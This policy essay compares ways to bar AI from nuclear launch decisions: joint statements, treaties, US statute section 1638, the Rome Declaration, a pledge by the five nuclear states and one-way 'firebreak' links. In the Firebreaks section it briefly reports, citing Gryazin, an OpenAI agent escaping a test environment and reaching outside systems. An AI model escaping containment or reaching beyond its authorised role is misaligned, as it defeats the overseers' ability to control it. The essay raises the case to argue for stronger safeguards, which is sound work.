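Supporters of declarations also hope that repetition will build a norm, a shared expectation that governments find hard to defy. Officers would learn the rule in training, officials would copy it into manuals, and foreign governments would complain if a new leader dropped it. The American pledge offers some evidence that this can happen. Biden repeated in October 2024 that a human should stay in the loop for "informing and executing" nuclear decisions (Liang, 2024, *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*). President Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI on his first day in office,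 yet his administration kept this pledge and used the same two verbs in May 2026.

But it also left out the phrase "all actions critical to". Nobody announced a change of policy, and no other government had a right to ask for an explanation. A government can narrow an informal promise in this way without breaking it.

### What a treaty would add

*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, a 2000 article by Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, compares formal and informal agreements on obligation, precision and delegation. Delegation means giving a court, commission or other third party authority to interpret and apply the rules. "Hard" law is strong on all three, and "soft" law is weak on at least one. The presidents' sentence is weak on all three. A treaty that banned machines from making nuclear decisions, without defining a decision or creating a body to settle disputes, would be strong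 only on obligation.

A signed treaty would at least settle the exact wording of a commitment. Without one, newspapers quoted two versions of what India's foreign secretary said about human control, and Treasury Secretary Bessent gave several versions of what Trump and Xi had agreed about military AI.

Treaties can also provide a forum for disputes. In 1972, Washington and Moscow set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where officials could privately discuss suspected violations of the SALT agreements. If American satellites detected something suspicious, Soviet officials had a chance to explain it before anyone made a public accusation. Members of a similar body for nuclear command could ask whether a new system still included a human decision, although states might often refuse to answer because the details are secret.

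A treaty's remaining advantage is that breaking it does a government more harm than breaking a declaration, so signing it is better evidence of the government's intentions. In a 1997 article on signalling, the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways for a government to show that it means what it says. It can "tie its hands", so that it suffers later if it goes back on its word, or it can "sink costs", by spending something now that a bluffer wouldn't. A sentence in a summit statement ties a government's hands very little and requires it to spend very little.

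Some invented numbers show when a treaty would do better. Suppose a government gains 2 from being believed, and a joint statement costs it 0.1. Honest and dishonest governments would both make the statement, so a rival would learn nothing from it. Now suppose that ratifying a treaty costs any government 1, and that exposure as a cheat costs another 10. If q is the chance of exposure, signing is a bad bargain for a dishonest government when:

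1 + 10q > 2

A treaty is a better signal of honesty than a statement only if the chance of exposing cheating is above 10 percent, or higher still if the cheating is valuable in itself. Below that level, dishonest governments would sign the treaty too. A treaty's legal force therefore can't fully make up for the difficulty of seeing inside a command system.

### The accidents agreement of 1971

The closest precedent for an agreement on nuclear command is the one the United States and the Soviet Union signed on 30 September 1971 to reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war. It was legally binding and took effect the same day, because President Nixon treated it as an executive agreement, which a president can conclude without Senate approval.

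Each government agreed to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Each promised to tell the other immediately if its warning systems detected unidentified objects, or signs of interference, that could create a risk of nuclear war. Each also agreed to give notice of missile launches that would go beyond its own territory in the other's direction.

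The duty to announce missile launches has worked best. The United States and the Soviet Union extended it in 1988, and when Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would keep giving notice under the 1988 agreement. Satellites detect the launches, so a missing notice would be obvious, and neither country wants the other to mistake a test for an attack.

The duty to report alarms has a poorer record. After the American false alarm of November 1979, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter to complain about the danger. Moscow kept its own false alarm of September 1983 secret, and the public learned of it only in the 1990s. Neither case is clearly a breach, because the text lets each government judge whether an incident could lead to war.

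Neither side could check the other's safeguards. Both already had good reason to prevent an accidental launch, so the promise probably changed little. A limit on AI in nuclear command would most resemble this part of the agreement, which is binding but imprecise, and neither side can see whether the other is complying. But the agreement has no end date and provides for consultations, which Washington and Moscow could use to discuss AI in warning systems without negotiating anything new.

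### Missiles aimed at the ocean

In January 1994 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin announced that they would stop aiming their strategic missiles at each other by the end of May. The pledge was not legally binding. American crews gave their Minuteman missiles new targets in the open ocean, so that an accidental launch would be less likely to kill anyone.

Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, estimated that the Russian General Staff could reverse the pledge by re-aiming its silo missiles in about ten seconds. He also wrote that a Russian missile fired without a target would automatically return to its wartime one. If so, the pledge did not protect Americans from an accidental Russian launch. Nobody could verify the pledge either, because a missile's target is a computer setting, and an inspector who read it would learn only where the missile was aimed during the visit.

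In January 2022 the five nuclear-weapon states jointly reaffirmed that none of their nuclear weapons were targeted at one another or at any other state. The promise had by then outlasted several American and Russian governments, but there is no public evidence of whether crews have always kept it. A pledge that software will not launch missiles would be similarly hard to verify if only a setting prevented the software from doing so.

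### Promises that outsiders can check

Nuclear testing is a fairer case for judging declarations, because other countries can detect an explosion. The Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Primer on Nuclear Declaration*, a guide to an earlier appeal by Nobel Prize winners, counts more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated a ban. A year later, President Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing, but promised to give notice first. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 with a series of tests it had prepared in secret, and the United States followed within weeks.

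The nuclear-testing moratoria of the 1990s have lasted much longer. The Soviet Union announced one in 1991, and the United States began its own in 1992. None of the five nuclear-weapon states openly carried out a nuclear explosion between China's last announced test in July 1996 and the end of 2025. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which was supposed to make the moratoria permanent, never entered into force. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

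The treaty deserves part of the credit for this, along with informal promises. Its signatories built a worldwide network of stations that detect explosions and sample the air for radioactive particles, and it operates even though the treaty isn't in force. Self-interest also helped. American laboratories learned to maintain warheads with computer simulations and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. The United States had also tested far more often than China, so a return to testing would probably help China more.

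The moratorium may be weakening. In October 2025 Trump ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, although his energy secretary said the planned tests would not be nuclear explosions. The United States later accused China of having tested secretly in 2020, which shows that governments can argue over very small explosions even with good monitoring.

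The pledge against destructive anti-satellite tests is more recent. In November 2021 Russia blew up one of its own satellites with a missile, leaving more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris. In April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct such tests, and more than 30 other governments later made the same promise. That December the UN General Assembly voted by 155 to 9 to encourage all states to do so. Russia and China voted against, and India abstained.

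No government that pledged not to destroy satellites in missile tests broke the pledge through 2025. It was easy to keep, since a test would endanger the testing country's own satellites and everyone would see the debris. Most of the governments that made it had never had a missile that could destroy a satellite. Four countries have destroyed a satellite with a missile, and only the United States among them made the pledge, without China, India or Russia. The pledge also leaves the United States free to keep its missiles and to test them without hitting anything.

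A promise not to automate nuclear launch would require governments to give up little, as the anti-satellite pledge did, because few leaders seem to want such a system. But it would be hard to verify, like the 1994 pledge on targeting. Governments would probably keep the promise until they saw an advantage in breaking it, and a rival could not tell when that happened. A promise about warning software would be even weaker, because militaries want to use machine-learning models in that software.

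### Sixty-seven senators

A treaty would need the approval of two-thirds of the US senators present. If all 100 vote, 34 can block it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty got only 48 votes in 1999. New START passed in 2010 with 71, after President Obama promised more than $80 billion for the nuclear weapons complex. A treaty on AI in nuclear command would have weaker verification than either, and opponents could say that it restricted the United States while Russia and China ignored it.

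Ratification is much easier in Russia and China, where legislatures approve what the leadership wants. American ratification is therefore a better signal than Russian or Chinese ratification, but a treaty also takes far more political effort from an American president than from the other two leaders.

Not every arms control agreement needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. In 1972 Congress approved the SALT I interim agreement by ordinary majorities in both houses. A president can also make lesser commitments by executive agreement, without Congress, as Nixon did in 1971. But under the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961, a president needs a treaty or an act of Congress to limit American armaments "in a militarily significant manner".

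Lawyers could argue that a ban on automated launch isn't militarily significant, because the Pentagon says a human is always in control and has announced no plans to change that. Such a ban might therefore become binding without a Senate vote, though senators would object to being left out. The same argument would be much harder to make for a limit on warning software.

Ratification also protects a treaty less than its difficulty suggests, because American presidents have left treaties without asking the Senate. George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving six months' notice, and Donald Trump left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in the same way in 2019.

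### What section 1638 requires

Congress could instead write a rule into American law, which takes only a majority in each house and the president's signature. Supporters say it has already done so, in section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025. Encode, a campaign group that helped to develop the provision, described it in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* as the first American law on AI in nuclear command and claimed that it keeps final authorisation "firmly under human control".

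The text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, is more modest. It opens with the "sense of Congress", a formal opinion without legal effect, that AI could make early-warning networks more secure and planning more efficient. It then sets out a policy that the use of AI "should not" compromise nuclear safeguards, which include the working of the weapons, the checking of orders and the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". The section contains no prohibition, penalty or reporting duty.

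Read literally, the phrase "in execution of" covers the people who carry out a decision after the president has made it. Congress assumed the president would decide, so it did not say that a machine may never decide, or what should happen if the president were dead. Encode's description reasonably reflects what the supporters wanted, but it goes further than the wording.

Some members of Congress had earlier sought a firmer limit. AIP's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* summarises a bill that had 20 Democratic and 5 Republican co-sponsors in the House in the previous Congress. The bill would have barred the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacked meaningful human control. A funding ban has more force than a statement of policy because officials who violate it break federal law.

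Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that in 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put a real prohibition into its draft defence act for 2027. The draft would forbid using AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The Republican majority accepted the language, most of which came from two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), also sets a policy of "maximizing autonomy" at the Pentagon, which suggests that legislators can support both military AI and a launch ban.

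The committee left out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed a week earlier. The House's version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon. It passed by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's bill with the Senate committee's draft, so the two chambers had not yet agreed on a single text.

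For American officials, even section 1638 binds slightly more than a joint statement does. A Pentagon lawyer can cite it, a committee can ask about it at a hearing, and it stays in force when a new president takes office. Pentagon policy is easier to change. On 5 June 2026 Trump told the department to rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons, which didn't require Congress. The Senate committee's ban would be much stronger than section 1638, because an official who approved an automatic launcher would be breaking the law.

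An American statute may reassure foreign governments more than a sentence in a summit statement does, even though it creates no obligation to them, because a forbidden programme would be difficult to hide from Congress, auditors and potential whistleblowers. A Russian or Chinese statute would be less reassuring, since neither legislature is likely to investigate its country's nuclear forces.

The test moratorium shows how a statute can support an informal promise between states. Congress passed a law in 1992 that paused American testing and then forbade it after September 1996 unless another country tested. India tested in 1998, which lifted the legal ban, but the United States still didn't resume. Congress could write a similar condition into a ban on automated launch, to reassure those who fear that only the United States would comply. But other countries can detect a nuclear test from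 the shaking it causes, and they would not know for certain when a rival had automated its launch system.

### The Rome Declaration

In July 2026 campaigners asked for a treaty. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) describes a three-day assembly of more than 200 people, held mostly at the pope's summer residence outside Rome. Participants included Nobel Prize winners, nuclear experts, religious leaders and AI specialists from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The assembly ended on 16 July with the Rome Declaration.

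No government signed the Rome Declaration. Diaz-Maurin (2026), in *AI for peace*, counts over a dozen Nobel laureates among the signatories, while Taboada and Torres Fonseca (2026), in *Nobel Prize winners sign the Rome Declaration*, report that more than 30 laureates gathered in Rome. AI specialists also took part, but this didn't commit their companies to anything.

The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) covers much more than nuclear command, including liability for AI developers and the elimination of nuclear weapons. Its third principle is that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The signatories call for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and launch systems, to preserve meaningful human control.

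The principle applies to any automated system, including the fixed rules of Perimeter. The treaty would apply only to AI, and might not cover Perimeter if negotiators defined AI as software that learns from data. But the treaty would cover more than the final decision. It would also apply to a government that recklessly integrated AI into a warning system while keeping a human in charge of launch.

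The signatories don't define "reckless". The word implies that some integration is acceptable, which could make militaries more willing to consider the treaty. But it could also make the treaty useless, because no government considers its own programme reckless.

In American criminal law, a person is usually reckless if he knows of a serious and unjustified risk and takes it anyway. That would be a poor test for a treaty. To prove a breach, the accuser would need to know what foreign officials had been told about their software, and the records that would show this are among the most secret a state has. Officials who had avoided learning of the risk might even be safer legally than those who had studied it.

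A standard of care would work better. Negotiators could list the precautions a careful government takes and treat integrating AI without them as reckless, whatever anyone knew or intended. *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), Nikita Gryazin's commentary for the European Leadership Network, offers a starting point. In his view, leaders must at least know when AI produced an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence levels, and have the authority and time to disregard it.

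A clause along these lines might forbid a state to use a learned model to assess an attack unless:

- the briefing identifies what the model contributed
- a second assessment reaches the leader without passing through the model
- people independent of the developers have tested the model and repeat the tests after every major change
- no output of the model can start a launch sequence.

Under this clause, software that detects hackers would be allowed without conditions, because it doesn't assess attacks. A model that combined satellite and radar data into a single score would violate the clause if the leader saw nothing else. The clause would not ensure "time to disregard", because a government with silo missiles could take every precaution on the list and still give its president only six minutes.

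The participants knew that definitions would be difficult. How to understand and define meaningful human control was a recurrent theme, according to *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026) by Pugwash, an organisation of scientists that has worked on nuclear dangers since the 1950s. ICN's *Nobel Laureates sign Rome Declaration on Nuclear Weapons and AI* reports that the physicist David Gross admitted the suggestions were simple and familiar. The declaration is useful mainly because it puts a treaty on the agenda by name, but it doesn't give diplomats a text they could negotiate from.

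### A pledge by the five

Gryazin takes the call for a treaty seriously but expects negotiations to be slow, and he wants states to build confidence in the meantime. They could begin with voluntary exchanges about how each keeps humans in control, notice of exercises that involve autonomous systems, and agreed procedures for discussing AI incidents. His model is the Vienna Document, a set of European rules for exchanging information about conventional forces. The precedent is mixed because Russia did not answer when Ukraine used those rules in February 2022 to ask about the troops on its border.

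Gryazin proposes that the five nuclear-weapon states use the P5 process, a forum where they already meet, to develop a common agenda on human control, incidents and AI-generated assessments in warning systems. A joint pledge would be an obvious first result, since each state has already made its own. It would not need ratification or the approval of the other NPT members, and it would bring in Russia, which has not agreed to any shared wording with the other four.

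The five made a similar declaration on 3 January 2022, when their leaders affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Within eight weeks Russia had invaded Ukraine and put its nuclear forces on higher alert. The statement didn't prevent nuclear threats, although nobody has used a nuclear weapon since. It does show that the five could agree on a text when relations were already bad.

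All five would probably agree today only to a pledge about the decision to use nuclear weapons, because the broader British and French wording also covers warning and advice. Britain and France could sign the narrow version and keep their own promise alongside it. But the narrow version could become the standard, and governments could then treat the broader promise as optional. The five could reduce that risk by calling the pledge a minimum and agreeing to report each year on how they carry it out. The pledge would not cover India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea.

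### Firebreaks

A promise is easier to believe if the equipment makes it hard to break. Like Kimball, Gryazin wants several layers of technical firebreaks so that an AI tool can't reach data or functions beyond its authorised role. He cites a recent incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and reached outside systems. As he says, the incident shows that assurances about a model's behaviour aren't enough, though it doesn't show that a language model could get into nuclear command.

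One such barrier is a link that carries data in only one direction. A warning model could send its assessment to a screen, but nothing on the model's side could reach the computer that composes launch orders. An officer would have to enter the order on a separate machine, and a physical switch could keep that machine disconnected until a second officer closed the switch. If the model malfunctioned or a hacker took it over, it could show false information but couldn't launch anything.

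Unlike most arms control measures, a firebreak benefits the country that installs it even if its rivals do nothing, so a government can install one without an agreement. It can also use the firebreak as a costly signal of the kind Fearon described, because a state that planned to automate its launches would be reluctant to rebuild its network around a barrier it meant to remove. The signal works only if rivals can see some of the hardware, perhaps in a demonstration, and they would still wonder about networks they hadn't seen.

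Firebreaks suit the narrow limit much better than the wide one, because a person can still carry a false assessment across the gap.

### The instruments compared

The table compares the main options for a ban on automated launch. The versions of the executive agreement and the treaty considered here do not include inspections, because nuclear-armed states seem unlikely to accept them.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | How a breach would show | Cost of exit | After a change of government |
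|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint statement or pledge by the five | Nobody in law | Leaks or foreign intelligence | Some embarrassment | Lasts if the new leaders repeat it |
| Section 1638 | American officials, loosely | Hearings, auditors or whistleblowers | A vote in Congress and the president's signature, or a veto override | Stays until Congress changes it |
| Senate committee's draft ban, if enacted | American officials, firmly | The same, with a clear rule to compare against | The same, but more conspicuous | Stays until Congress changes it |
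| Executive agreement | The states that sign | Leaks or intelligence, then consultations | Diplomatic protest, and rivals may leave too | Stays in force, but a new president can end it |
| Ratified treaty | The states that ratify | Leaks or intelligence, then a formal dispute procedure | Months of public notice, and rivals may leave too | Stays in force, but an American president can withdraw |
| Firebreak | Nobody in law, but it physically blocks the system | The owner's engineers would know, and foreigners might not | The time and money to rebuild | Stays until someone removes it |

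Replacing a joint statement with a treaty changes the legal duty and the consequences of withdrawing much more than the chance of detecting a breach. In the Western democracies, a statute might expose cheating better than a treaty, because it gives legislators and whistleblowers a domestic rule to enforce. A joint pledge that each government backed with its own law and firebreaks could therefore restrain the United States, Britain and France about as well as a treaty without inspections. It would restrain Russia and China less, because their leaders can change the law as easily as the policy. With those two countries, a treaty's main advantages would be an agreed text, a place to raise suspicions, and some warning if they decided to withdraw openly.
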